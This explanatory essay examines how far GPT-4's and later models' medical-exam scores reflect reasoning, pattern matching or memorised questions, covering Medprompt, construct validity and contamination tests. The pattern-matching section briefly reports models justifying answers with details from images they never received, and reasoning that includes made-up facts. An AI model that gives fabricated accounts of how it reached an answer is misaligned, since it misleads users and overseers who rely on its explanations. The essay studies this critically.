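The 81.7% score is higher than the 78.87% from March 2023, probably because the model had changed. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) state in *From Medprompt to o1* that the original Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a version from November 2023. Comparing 90.2% with 78.87% therefore credits the prompt with some of the newer model's improvement. On the same model, the gain is 8.5 points, from 81.7% to 90.2%, which removes nearly half of the errors.

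Nori, Lee and colleagues point out that the gain measured for each part depends on the order in which they added the parts. Still, switching from random to similar examples produced the smallest gain, when it should have produced the largest if Medprompt worked mainly by showing GPT-4 a nearly identical case.

Written reasoning contributed the most, although it had added nothing in the March test. GPT-4 Turbo may have been better at using it, or the examples may have shown what useful reasoning looks like where a bare instruction did not. The score also depended on who wrote the reasoning. With five fixed examples and no vote, GPT-4 scored 83.8% with reasoning written by clinicians and 86.9% with reasoning it had written itself. It scored 83.9% with random examples and no reasoning, practically the same as with the clinicians' reasoning. GPT-4's reasoning was longer and went through the case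 in smaller steps, and the researchers suggest that it may have suited the model better. They also suggest that the clinicians' reasoning may have carried assumptions that didn't hold for every question.

Trying many prompts on the same questions risks choosing one that suits those questions by luck. To guard against this, Medprompt's developers set aside a random 20% of each question set and did not look at it until they had finished the design. Across nine sets, Medprompt averaged 91.3% on the held-back questions and 90.6% on those used during development, so the design had not simply adapted to the development questions. This check covers only the choice of prompt, not whether GPT-4 had seen any of the questions in training.

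Little in Medprompt is specific to medicine apart from the training questions. It beat the zero-shot prompt by an average of 7.3 points on eight further sets, in subjects such as law, accounting, philosophy and nursing, and by an average of 7.1 points on the medical sets. Medprompt seems to improve how GPT-4 approaches exam questions in general.

### o1-preview and built-in reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, which is a model trained to produce a chain of thought before answering without being asked. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and the training makes the successful kinds more likely. Users cannot read o1-preview's chain of thought.

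Nori, Usuyama and colleagues list o1-preview at 96.0% on four-option MedQA and label the result zero-shot. GPT-4o, which by default does not reason the way o1-preview does, scored 84.4% with a zero-shot prompt. Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* gives more detailed figures: o1-preview averaged 94.9% with a plain prompt, and a vote over 15 runs added 1.1 points. The published 96.0% therefore matches the score from the vote rather than the plain-prompt average, although the prompts contained no solved examples. With the plain prompt, o1-preview scored 91.8% on the Self-Assessments and 94.0% on the Sample Exam.

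Solved examples had helped GPT-4 but made o1-preview worse on MedQA. Five random examples lowered its score by 1.4 points, to 93.5%, and five similar ones lowered it by 2.2, to 92.7%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have confused the model. The effect was smaller and less consistent on other benchmarks. Similar examples lowered the score by 0.3 points on the Sample Exam and 0.6 on the Self-Assessments but raised it by 1.2 on MedMCQA. Across all the benchmarks, they lowered the average from 94.2% to 93.7%.

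Examples do help some reasoning models. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark built from real clinical text, found that five examples improved the results of 91 out of 95 models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which rose from 44.2 to 51.4. The type of task may explain the difference. A multiple-choice question makes clear what counts as an answer, but a task based on a patient's record may require a specific kind of output that the instruction describes poorly, so examples can help more. o1-preview also had little room to improve on MedQA, because by 2024 its score was already close to the maximum. Google researchers had found wrong answer keys, missing information and ambiguous wording in a small share of the questions, so even a perfect doctor would probably not score 100%.

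A reasoning model can work through a question before answering, even when the prompt is zero-shot. GPT-4's zero-shot score in March 2023 rested on one token per question. Given the same question and no examples, o1-preview first writes out a chain of reasoning, as it was trained to do. In effect, much of what Medprompt did with an elaborate prompt had moved into the model's weights. When told to hurry and return only the answer, o1-preview could still reason before replying, and it scored 94.3% on MedQA. It scored 95.1% when told to take its time.

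The gap between GPT-4's 78.87% and o1-preview's 96.0% therefore reflects a better model, far more computation per question, and a vote. Medprompt's 90.2% is a fairer comparison with 96.0%, because it also includes written reasoning and a vote. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues estimated that running all 1,273 MedQA questions cost about $5 at the time for GPT-4o with a few examples, which scored around 88%. GPT-4o with Medprompt scored around 92% for about $50, and o1-preview with a vote over five runs scored around 96% for about $500.

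### How to read a zero-shot score

A zero-shot score is a lower bound on what a model can score with the best available prompt. For GPT-4, the best prompt scored a good deal higher than the plainest one. The size of this gap varies from model to model, and a poor choice of prompting method can greatly understate what a model can do.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, report an extreme case. They tested a small version of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, on the 4,183 MedMCQA questions that GPT-4 had also answered. With the same weights and questions throughout, it scored 47.6% with a zero-shot prompt, 41.9% when asked for written reasoning and 35.7% with three solved examples. Its best score, 51.8%, came from ignoring its written output and taking the letter it gave the highest probability. Part of this spread has little to do with medicine, because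 the researchers cut responses off at 256 tokens and marked any answer their software could not read as wrong. GPT-4's test in 2023 avoided such losses by allowing only valid letters, so its later gains must have come from something other than better-formatted answers.

The lower bound applies to scores on these questions, not to medical ability. Scores could still overstate that ability if GPT-4 had memorised questions or used clues in the answer options, and better prompts might even make these shortcuts more effective.

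The small gain from examples also doesn't show whether GPT-4 was recalling or reasoning. A model would need no examples if it had memorised the answers or could work through every case unaided. A large gain would have been no easier to interpret, because examples can also raise scores on questions that call for hardly any reasoning. GPT-3 gained almost seven points from examples on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, more than GPT-4 did on any medical set in the table.

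The 3.4 points gained from written reasoning could come from reasoning or from better recall. They look like better evidence of reasoning because a model that had simply stored the answers should not need to write anything first. But writing can also help recall, since once a model has written the name of a disease, the standard treatment may be the most likely text to follow. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues cite an experiment in which models improved after producing meaningless intermediate tokens, which suggests that extra computation can help even when the text contains no argument. GPT-4 had already passed comfortably without written steps, so most of its right answers did not depend on them.

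## Three views of what the scores show

Researchers mostly accept GPT-4's exam scores but disagree about how the model arrived at its answers and whether a high score means the same for a machine as for a medical student. Nori and colleagues concluded in 2023 that GPT-4 has broad medical knowledge and can reason with it (the reasoning view). Critics reply that recall and pattern matching produced many of the right answers (the pattern-matching view). Other researchers doubt that an exam written for people measures clinical ability in a language model (the validity view).

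### The reasoning view

Nori and colleagues do not set out a formal argument, but their case rests on four premises:

1. GPT-4 is a general-purpose model. Nobody trained it specially for medicine, yet it outscored models that developers had adapted to medicine.
2. The researchers paid for official questions that were not freely available, and they found no sign that GPT-4 had memorised them.
3. Many of the questions describe a patient at length and ask what is wrong or what to do next, so a single stored fact is often not enough.
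4. In conversation, GPT-4 could explain a diagnosis and rewrite a case so that a different answer became right.

One view is that GPT-4 can reason about the medicine in the exam, and that its scores indicate how useful it could be in medical education and, with expert oversight, in clinical work.

The first premise has held up well. Later in 2023, Nori, Lee and colleagues strengthened it by showing that GPT-4 with Medprompt beat Google's specialised Med-PaLM 2. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports a similar result from a later study in *Nature Medicine*. On US licensing questions, Google's general-purpose Gemini scored 97.4%, while two AI tools built for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, scored 89.6% and 88.4%.

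These results show that a model can score highly without specialised training, but not that it reasons, because it could have picked up thousands of associations between symptoms and diseases from general text.

The second premise covers only the Self-Assessments, because the Sample Exam was free to download.

In support of the third view, Nori and colleagues put particular weight on GPT-4's results on Step 3. The public benchmarks offer some further support, because GPT-4 scored about nine points higher on the long questions in MedQA than on the very short ones in MedMCQA. If it were only recalling facts, the short questions might have been easier. But the two sets differ in much besides length, and a long description also contains more cues for pattern matching.

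### One patient, several answers

The fourth premise rests mainly on one long session with GPT-4. The opening prompt describes a medical student who is considering the case of a 28-year-old man who has blood in his urine and lived in sub-Saharan Africa until six months ago. The man's urea nitrogen and creatinine are high, which suggests that his kidneys are working poorly. From six possible causes, GPT-4 chose schistosomiasis, a parasitic worm infection that is common in the region and can cause both problems. It also gave a reason for thinking each of the other causes less likely.

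The researchers then told GPT-4 that the student had picked malacoplakia, a rare inflammatory condition that forms soft yellowish plaques, usually in the bladder. GPT-4 answered that malacoplakia seldom impairs the kidneys this much and that the patient's history pointed to a far more common disease. When asked why the student might have chosen it, GPT-4 suggested that she had focused on the blood in the urine, which both diseases can cause, and had overestimated the chance of a rare disease. It then wrote her an encouraging note. Nori and colleagues compare this to theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person is thinking.

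Next the researchers asked for the smallest change that would make acute kidney injury the best answer. GPT-4 proposed that the man had recently started taking a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug, such as ibuprofen, for joint pain, and explained that these drugs can reduce blood flow to the kidneys. When asked to change the laboratory results too, it raised urea nitrogen from 75 to 120 mg/dL and creatinine from 3.8 to 6.5 mg/dL. It also lowered the share of eosinophils, white blood cells that often multiply in parasitic infections, from 5% to 2%, which makes a worm infection less likely.

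For the original case, GPT-4 ranked nine possible causes, three of which were not among the options, and suggested an order for further questions and tests.

The rewriting is the most impressive part, because a model that had only stored a link between Africa, blood in the urine and schistosomiasis would have no obvious way to determine which laboratory values to change, or in which direction. But in the case as Nori and colleagues print it, the new drug appears only in GPT-4's list of changes and not in the description of the patient, so a student who read only the description would not know he was taking it. GPT-4 also called a white-cell count of 9,800 slightly elevated, although that is within the usual adult range. The researchers chose this one session as an illustration and did not score it. They warn that experts must check anything GPT-4 produces in this way.

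GPT-4's explanations are much weaker evidence. As with the heartburn question, an explanation given after an answer may not describe how the model reached it, and this conversation was separate from the scored tests. Once "schistosomiasis" appears in the conversation, the model predicts what text comes next, and a persuasive case for that diagnosis is a likely continuation however the model reached it.

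Gu and colleagues later found clear examples of this problem in newer models. Some models correctly answered a question about an image they had not received, then justified the answer with details supposedly from the image. Others gave medically sound explanations for wrong answers.

This objection does not apply to the rewritten case, because GPT-4 was doing a new task rather than describing how it had reached its earlier answer, and a doctor can judge the rewrite itself. The session shows that GPT-4 could change the parts of this case in a medically sensible way when asked. It does not show whether GPT-4 did anything similar when it chose an answer letter.

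### The pattern-matching view

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether models that do well on medical benchmarks reason through the problems or exploit statistical patterns in their training data. The Stanford team included Nigam Shah, who has written widely on the use of language models in medicine. Together with work by Maxime Griot and colleagues in Belgium, their argument runs roughly as follows:

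1. Training on text teaches a model which findings, diagnoses and answers tend to occur together, whether or not it also learns why.
2. Exam questions are full of such regularities, so a model can often choose the right option without working through the case.
3. A model that does work through the case should still answer correctly when the medicine stays the same and only the familiar pattern changes.
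4. Accuracy falls when researchers break the pattern.

The conclusion is that scores on familiar questions overstate how well the models reason.

The third premise yields a testable prediction. Bedi and colleagues took MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". The patient was unchanged, so in their view the reasoning was too, and a model that reasons should have kept its score. All six models they tested scored lower, including GPT-4o, but they did not test the original GPT-4.

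Breaking a pattern can make a question harder even for someone who reasons, so a drop in accuracy is not necessarily a sign of pattern matching. To choose "None of the other answers", an examinee has to be confident that every other option is wrong, while the original question only required seeing which option was best. Even a good student's accuracy might therefore drop slightly, so the size of the drop matters more than whether there is one.

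*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that replaced real medical knowledge with fiction. A physician invented an organ called the Glianorex and wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words. The models then wrote 488 exam-style questions between them in English, each with four options, and translated them into French.

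The models had not seen the textbooks, and the organ does not exist, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. They still averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who had each taken at least one Step of the USMLE in the previous five years tried 100 of the English questions, and both scored 27%, about what guessing would give.

Griot and colleagues also read some of the reasoning that another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote out for these questions. The reasoning sometimes included made-up facts about the organ or relied on the assumption that a fictional autoimmune disease would behave like real ones. It also openly included exam technique, such as preferring a highly specific option when the others were generic.

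GPT-3.5 got only about half of the Self-Assessment questions right, even with real medical knowledge to draw on, so the official practice questions must be much harder to guess than the Glianorex questions. The Glianorex result therefore does not mean that GPT-4 could have got 64% on the official questions without knowing any medicine. Language models wrote the Glianorex questions and may have made the right options stand out in ways that other language models pick up. Griot and colleagues used two different models to write the questions, which guards against the quirks of one model but not against patterns common to both models.

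The experiment also counts against part of the pattern-matching view. Supporters of that view often mention memorised recall together with pattern matching, but the models did well with nothing to recall. Some of what they did, such as applying general medical principles to an unfamiliar disease, might count as reasoning.

Models with higher MedQA scores also tended to score higher on the English Glianorex questions. MedQA scores statistically accounted for about 60% of the variation in Glianorex scores between models. Griot and colleagues suggest that progress on medical benchmarks therefore comes partly from better pattern recognition. That is possible, but better reasoning might also raise scores on both tests.

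The dispute is partly about what counts as reasoning. Gu and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a model diagnosing pneumonia because cough and fever often occur with it in the training data, not because of anything in the patient's X-ray. Yet a doctor who hears about a cough and a fever will also think of pneumonia, and will usually be right to do so. The shortcut and reasoning should lead to different answers when some other detail in the case rules pneumonia out. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* examines this kind of case and disputes that high exam scores reflect robust reasoning.

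Bedi and colleagues worry that, in practice, a model that depends on familiar patterns will fail with unfamiliar patients. They recommend that, for now, models assist clinicians rather than act on their own.

### The validity view

A licensing exam tests a sample of what a candidate knows, and examiners infer from the result whether the candidate is ready to practise. The inference works reasonably well for people, and researchers have checked it on them. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) cites research on how USMLE scores relate to doctors' later professional success. It compares the exam to the SAT, which American colleges use as a rough guide to how applicants will do as students. The exam's developers also refined it over decades by observing human candidates.

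None of that evidence concerns language models, and Alaa and colleagues see "no compelling reason" to assume that the exam serves the same purpose for these models. They conclude that researchers must test the link between exam scores and clinical ability before basing clinical claims on the scores.

A person who can answer 84% of these questions has usually spent years in lectures and on hospital wards. They can probably also take a patient's history, notice that someone looks ill, and recognise when they need help. A multiple-choice exam can leave out most of these skills because people who have the knowledge it tests tend to have them too, but a language model may have the knowledge without the skills.

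Alaa and colleagues borrow their main concept, construct validity, from psychology. It is the extent to which a test measures what its users want to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955 for traits such as depression, which nobody can read off an instrument the way they read a temperature. A questionnaire about depression should agree with psychiatrists' diagnoses and cover low mood, sleep and appetite. Differences in its scores should come only from differences in depression.

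Researchers can run the same checks on a medical benchmark. They can test whether a model's score predicts its accuracy on real cases, whether the questions cover what doctors deal with, and whether the models that score highest on the exam also perform best in the clinic. Alaa and colleagues tried this for MedQA with records from a large hospital and reported significant gaps.

One of Alaa's co-authors, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, had already criticised the use of medical exams as benchmarks in a 2025 article with Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer. Alaa and colleagues cite it for the point that clinical practice looks very little like the exam. In an interview for the Science News article *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Raji said that deciding to deploy systems based on unrepresentative tests leads to "a lot of hubris". She recommended asking clinicians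 how they actually work and collecting the questions people ask a model in pilot projects.

The validity view is strongest for MedQA. Alaa and colleagues and Griot and colleagues both treat its American questions as official material, which the USMLE program disputes. If the program is right, the research on USMLE scores and later careers does not directly cover MedQA, even for human candidates. Yet Alaa and colleagues found that MedQA was the most commonly used test in the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. GPT-4's 84% comes from the USMLE's own practice material, so this criticism does not apply to it.

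The problem extends beyond medicine. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, warns that a high score on a benchmark with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

One could object that this standard would undermine any test, including one that replaced the exam. Alaa and colleagues largely accept this, noting that a simulated conversation with a patient is also a constructed test that needs validation. They want hospitals to check public benchmarks against their own records, which could stay in the hospital. Some researchers would prefer to skip benchmarks and measure how a model affects doctors' decisions. Alaa and colleagues reply that this usually requires building the model into a health system, which most researchers cannot do.

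The validity view is compatible with either account of how GPT-4 found its answers. A model might reason well about tidy exam cases but struggle with a patient's real records, which include irrelevant details and lack some results. A pattern matcher might be useful in a clinic where most patients have common diseases. But the accounts overlap in practice, and Alaa and colleagues wonder whether MedQA measures clinical knowledge or "spurious statistical pattern matching".

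### How positions have moved

Nori and colleagues accepted part of the validity view from the start. They wrote in 2023 that there was "a large gap" between doing well on exams and being useful in a clinic, and that their scores might not reflect how GPT-4 would do on a live USMLE.

Two years later, Harsha Nori, the GPT-4 study's lead author, was much more critical of the exam itself. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, a Microsoft post introducing new work on diagnosis, Dominic King and Nori (2025) state that multiple-choice questions "favor memorization over deep understanding" and that such tests make AI systems look more competent than they are. This comes close to what the critics had been saying.

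*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the post, is more cautious, saying only that such tests "risk overstating model competence". It says a one-step quiz can hide whether a model settles on a diagnosis too early, orders tests indiscriminately or sticks to its first idea. In the paper's alternative, the model starts with a few sentences about a patient and must request all other information one step at a time, as a doctor would.

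The same paper credits the best models with "both broad and deep medical understanding" and the ability to reason across specialties, partly because they far outscored a group of doctors on the new test. The team had evidently lost confidence in the exam, but not in the models. It also had practical reasons to move on from the exam. The best models were by then scoring so close to perfect that the exam could hardly distinguish between them, and Microsoft had a new benchmark and diagnostic system to present.

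Eric Horvitz is harder to assign to one view. He co-wrote the 2023 study and the work on sequential diagnosis, but also the paper in which Gu and colleagues write that current benchmarks "reward test-taking tricks over medical understanding". Gu and colleagues also found that newer models did better than older ones even when cues and shortcuts were removed, and they accept this as a real, if modest, gain in capability.

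These later statements carry some weight because they come from people who know the original study well. But they include no new analysis of GPT-4's 2023 answers, so they are not evidence of how the model produced those answers.

### Where the views part

The disagreement turns largely on six questions of fact:

1. *Had GPT-4 seen the questions in training?* If it had memorised many of them, its score would say little about reasoning. If it did equally well on questions it could not have seen, recall of stored questions would explain very little.
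2. *How much does the score depend on the answer options?* A model that relies on cues in the options should do much worse when researchers remove or change them.
3. *Does the answer change when the case changes?* A model that reasons from the patient's details should revise its answer when a decisive detail changes, and keep it when an irrelevant one does.
4. *What happens inside the model before it answers?* It might go straight from a familiar cue to an answer, or it might first compute something in between, such as a diagnosis on the way to a treatment.
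5. *Does model size explain the scores?* A larger model can store more facts, but it may also be better at combining them.
6. *Do exam scores predict clinical work?* The validity view depends mainly on this question, and a strong link would answer much of its criticism even if nobody knew how the models found their answers.

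## Had the model seen the questions?

A test is contaminated when its questions appear in the training data of the model that takes it. If GPT-4 had stored the official practice questions with their answers, it could have scored 84% on them and far less on a new exam. For that to happen, the training text would have to contain the answers, or discussions that give them away, as well as the questions, and training would have to leave enough of a trace in the weights for the model to use. A question that appeared once on an obscure page, without its answer, may have made no difference.

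OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so outsiders have tested whether the model can recite the questions and how well it does on exams too recent for it to have seen. OpenAI searched the training data for questions from more than 30 exams, including a medical one, but not the USMLE.

### Asking GPT-4 to finish the question

Nori and colleagues tested for recitation with a procedure they call MELD, short for "memorization effects Levenshtein detector". For each question, it has four steps:

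1. Split the text of the question in half.
2. Give the model the first half as a prompt, on a setting that makes it always continue with the most probable token.
3. Let the model write as many tokens as the real second half contains.
4. Measure how closely the continuation matches the real second half.

The measure comes from the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The algorithm in the paper converts this into a similarity,

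*s* = 2*M* / *T*,

where *M* is the number of characters that match in order and *T* is the total number of characters in both texts. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and Nori and colleagues count anything from 0.95 upwards as a near-exact match.

Take the invented question "Which vitamin prevents scurvy?" and suppose that the model receives only "Which vitamin". The real remainder, "prevents scurvy?", has 16 characters, including the space and the question mark. Four possible continuations would score as follows:

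| Continuation | Characters | Matching characters | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| prevents scurvy? | 16 | 16 | 1.00 |
| prevents scurvy | 15 | 15 | 0.97 |
| stops scurvy? | 13 | 10 | 0.69 |
| prevents rickets? | 17 | 11 | 0.67 |

The last figure is 2 × 11 / (16 + 17). MELD would count only the top two continuations as matches. "Stops scurvy?" means the same as the original, but it scores hardly any higher than a question about a different disease.

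Half of a typical MedQA question is nearly 60 words long and often includes a patient's age, pulse and blood results. A model would almost never reproduce all that by luck, so a near-exact match is good evidence that it has memorised the text.

In SQuAD 2.0, a public set of questions about Wikipedia articles, Nori and colleagues found that GPT-4 regenerated 17% of the items with 99% overlap. On the official USMLE questions, the overlap never reached 50%.

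MELD found memorised text from SQuAD in GPT-4, so its failure to find any from the USMLE is some evidence that GPT-4 had not seen the questions. The evidence is weak, because copies of SQuAD are all over the internet, and models reproduce text far more readily when it occurs many times in their training data. MELD could easily miss a question that GPT-4 saw only once or twice. Nori and colleagues likewise say that a match probably means the model memorised the text, but that the absence of a match doesn't mean the text was absent from training.

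Later work shows that a model can fail to regenerate much of what it was trained on. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) examined models that had certainly seen the questions, because they had been fine-tuned on medical question sets. When researchers removed answer options from the questions, the models regenerated only 14% to 21% of the missing options.

Another limitation of MELD is that it tests whether a model can reproduce a question's wording, while remembering the answer is enough to help in an exam. A student may remember that the case of the man from sub-Saharan Africa was schistosomiasis without being able to recite a line of it. Similarly, a model might link a few details of a case to its answer and still fail to reproduce the wording. The base model might have recited more, but Nori and colleagues report no separate MELD result for it.

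"Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems" also argues that exposure is unlikely because the official questions were behind a paywall. Only the Self-Assessments were, and paying customers can still copy or discuss those questions online. The Sample Exam was free to download as three PDF files, which are listed in the paper's appendix.

The Sample Exam's date is better evidence that GPT-4 hadn't seen the questions. The web addresses of the three files contain "2021-10". *Collaborative intelligence in AI*, which tests several copies of GPT-4 answering as a council, dates the questions' release to June 2022 and concludes that GPT-4 cannot have seen them, because its training data end in September 2021. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a small part of GPT-4's data is more recent, and the date of a file doesn't show when its questions first appeared.

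MedQA has been public since 2020, so GPT-4 is more likely to have seen it than either official set. Yet it scored about five points lower on MedQA than on the official questions. MedQA may be harder, but if GPT-4's correct answers came mainly from exposure to the questions, we would expect it to score highest on MedQA.

### OpenAI's search of the training data

OpenAI could compare exam questions with the training data directly. It reduced both to letters and digits, then picked three 50-character stretches at random from each question. If any of them appeared in the training data, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated. It then recalculated GPT-4's score without the contaminated questions.

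The medical exam in this check was the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program, the study course for specialists in internal medicine. OpenAI counted 200 of its 1,080 questions (18.52%) as contaminated. GPT-4 answered 73.00% of these correctly and 75.11% of the rest, so its score was about 75% with or without the contaminated questions.

Because the contaminated group is small, the two-point difference has a margin of error of almost seven points. Exposure could therefore have raised GPT-4's score on those 200 questions by up to about five points. Those questions make up less than a fifth of the test, so that would have raised the total score by less than one point.

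The search had errors in both directions, as OpenAI acknowledges. Fifty characters without spaces is only about ten words. The stock phrase "Which of the following is the most appropriate next step in management" has 59 letters, so a 50-character stretch from it would match many web pages, whether or not GPT-4 had seen the question. Such false matches put unseen questions in the contaminated group and could hide a real benefit from exposure. The search would also miss a reworded or translated copy of a question. OpenAI compared only the questions, sometimes without their options, and never the answers, so a match doesn't show that GPT-4 had seen the solution.

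On other exams, the differences go in both directions. On the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, GPT-4 scored 64% on contaminated questions and 84% on the others. On multiple-choice questions in English literature, it scored 76% on contaminated questions and 60% on the others. The groups are small and their questions differ in difficulty, so the LSAT gap doesn't show that seeing the questions made GPT-4 worse at them, and the medical result also needs to be read with caution. OpenAI's check does establish that GPT-4 could score about 75% on 880 medical questions for which a direct search had found no copy.

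### Exams newer than the training data

An exam held after a model's training data cutoff avoids most of these problems. The model could not have memorised the questions, so there is no need to test whether it can recite them.

The largest test of this kind on GPT-4 used the written German licensing exam. Meyer, Riese and Streichert (2024), in *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, chose the exams of October 2021, April 2022 and October 2022 because all three came after September 2021. They could use the original questions instead of imitations because the German authorities publish them after each exam. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 796 of 937 questions correctly, or 85%, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5.

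GPT-4 did better than about 93% of the German students on the October 2021 exam, 99% on the April 2022 exam and 93% on the October 2022 exam. If stray copies of the first exam in its more recent data had helped it, its standing should have fallen by the third, but it did not. When GPT-4 chose no option or several, the researchers repeated the question up to four times, which makes the procedure a little more generous than the one-letter test.

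The family medicine exam on which Wang and colleagues found a score of 84% also dates from October 2022. GPT-4 passed Japan's exam of February 2023, but by a smaller margin than on the American practice questions. According to *Performance of Generative Pretrained Transformer on the National Medical Licensing Examination*, it scored 82.7% on the essential questions, where the pass mark was 80.0%, and 77.2% on the others, where the pass mark was 74.6%. The researchers had first tuned their prompts on the 2022 exam. The language and the exam's difficulty may each account for part of the smaller margin.

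When Nori, Usuyama and colleagues tested o1-preview, they built a new benchmark from Japan's February 2024 medical licensing exam to avoid questions the model might have seen in training. They kept the 275 questions that had five options, one right answer and no image, and left them in Japanese. The pass mark is typically around 80%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 87.3% with five solved examples in the prompt. With zero-shot prompts, GPT-4o scored 92.7% and o1-preview 98.2%.

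GPT-4 Turbo cannot have trained on the questions, because OpenAI released the version in the study in November 2023, three months before the exam. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o and o1-preview. The versions tested came out in August and September 2024, after the exam, so the argument that they hadn't seen the questions relies on the stated end dates of their training data. o1-preview's lead over the other models was larger on the long questions, which usually describe a patient, than on the short ones. It also scored slightly higher on the exam (98.2%) than on MedQA (96.0%), which had been public for four years. The researchers conclude that memorisation of well-known benchmarks cannot fully explain its performance.

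*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2026) tests whether four models did better on Japan's 2019 exam than on its 2025 one. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok-4. Japan published the 2025 questions and answers in late April that year, after all four models' training cutoffs.

Together, the four models answered 96.4% of the 2019 questions and 96.3% of the 2025 questions correctly, and none showed a significant difference between the years. The newer exam was somewhat easier for students, which could hide a small advantage from exposure to the older one. But comparing questions of similar difficulty shows no consistent pattern. The models did about three points better on the old exam for moderately difficult questions and about four points better on the new exam for the hardest ones.

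In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) took 50 questions from a published book for board exams and wrote 50 new ones. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered all of them in English and Turkish with a zero-shot prompt. They scored 98.4% on the published questions and 97.0% on the new ones. The difference of 1.4 points has a 90% confidence interval of −1.3 to 4.1, which is within the five-point margin the researchers had chosen in advance to define equivalence.

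Five points is a wide margin when the models got only 2.3% of all answers wrong. They made 8 errors in 500 answers on the published questions and 15 in 500 on the new ones. That is almost twice as many, but one question in each group accounts for five of the errors, so the ratio means little. The models answered 88 of 100 questions correctly every time, so the test has very little room to show an advantage from having seen the questions, though it does rule out a large one.

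All these comparisons have a further weakness, which is that new questions are seldom about new medicine. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues point out that their new questions draw on the same standard knowledge as the old ones, and a licensing exam has to cover the same common diseases every year. A model that couldn't have memorised a new question about chlamydia may still have seen many similar ones.

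### Rebuilding a question from its options

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) looked for signs that a model had already seen individual questions. They showed it the answer options and asked it to write the question. They reasoned that a model that can reconstruct a particular case from four short phrases may well have seen that case before.

Researchers tested 14 models from six developers on 3,076 questions in September 2026. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets, a newer collection of cases written for USMLE preparation. Each model answered the questions first with the options shown and then without them, and every model scored lower without them. The rebuilding test left out PubMedQA, whose options are always yes, no and maybe, and used the remaining 2,576 questions. The main analysis covers 12 of the models.

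Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each rebuilt question had the same meaning as the original. When tested, it accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases of real questions and rejected all 156 deliberate mismatches.

The best models rebuilt about a quarter of the questions. Rates ranged from 9.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.8% for Qwen 3.7 Plus. All 12 models were more accurate on the questions they could rebuild, answering 88.4% of them correctly on average, compared with 81.0% of the others.

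Suppose that memory caused the entire difference. A model's total score is

*A* = *A*ₙ + *r*(*A*ᵣ − *A*ₙ),

where *r* is the share of questions it could rebuild, *A*ᵣ is its accuracy on those and *A*ₙ its accuracy on the rest. The second term is what the advantage on rebuilt questions adds to the total. The table gives it for five of the models.

| Model | Questions rebuilt (%) | Accuracy on these (%) | Accuracy on the rest (%) | Added to total score (points) |
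|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8 | 94.0 | 88.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9 | 93.2 | 88.6 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1 | 92.3 | 88.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15.5 | 87.2 | 75.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3 | 74.5 | 61.6 | 1.2 |

For all 12 models, the amount is less than two points. The true amount could be higher, because a model may have memorised the answer to a question it could not rebuild. But most of the correct answers in the study were to questions the model could not rebuild, and accuracy on those questions remained high.

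Even the two points may have little to do with memory, because a model can often infer a question from its options. If the options are vitamins A, B12, C and D, anyone who knows some medicine might guess that the question is about a deficiency disease, and scurvy is an obvious candidate. The judge would accept "Lack of which vitamin causes scurvy?" as a match. A model with more medical knowledge would guess more questions correctly in this way and would also answer more of them correctly. That could explain why higher-scoring models also rebuilt more questions (the correlation was 0.87).

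Nananukul and Kejriwal ran several checks to separate inference from memory:

- Two independent runs of Claude Opus 5.5 read 120 of the accepted questions. Both rated 107 of them as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge, and neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This check is weak, since the instructions had told the models not to invent details about patients.
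- The models received the first half of 180 questions and had to complete them, much as in MELD. In one version of the prompt they were told which data set the question came from. This made no difference to the average overlap with the real text, and near-verbatim completions were very rare, at 10 out of 2,160 with the name of the data set and 4 out of 2,160 without it.
- A statistical analysis compared models on the same question. If memory had helped, the models that could rebuild a question should have answered it correctly more often than the models that could not. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

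The last check is the most informative because it removes differences in difficulty between questions. It suggests that the 7.4 points arose mainly because some questions are easy both to guess from their options and to answer. The study doesn't report a rebuilding rate for questions written after the models' release, which would show how often a model can rebuild a question by inference alone. If that rate were also about a quarter, rebuilding a question would be almost no evidence that the model had seen it.

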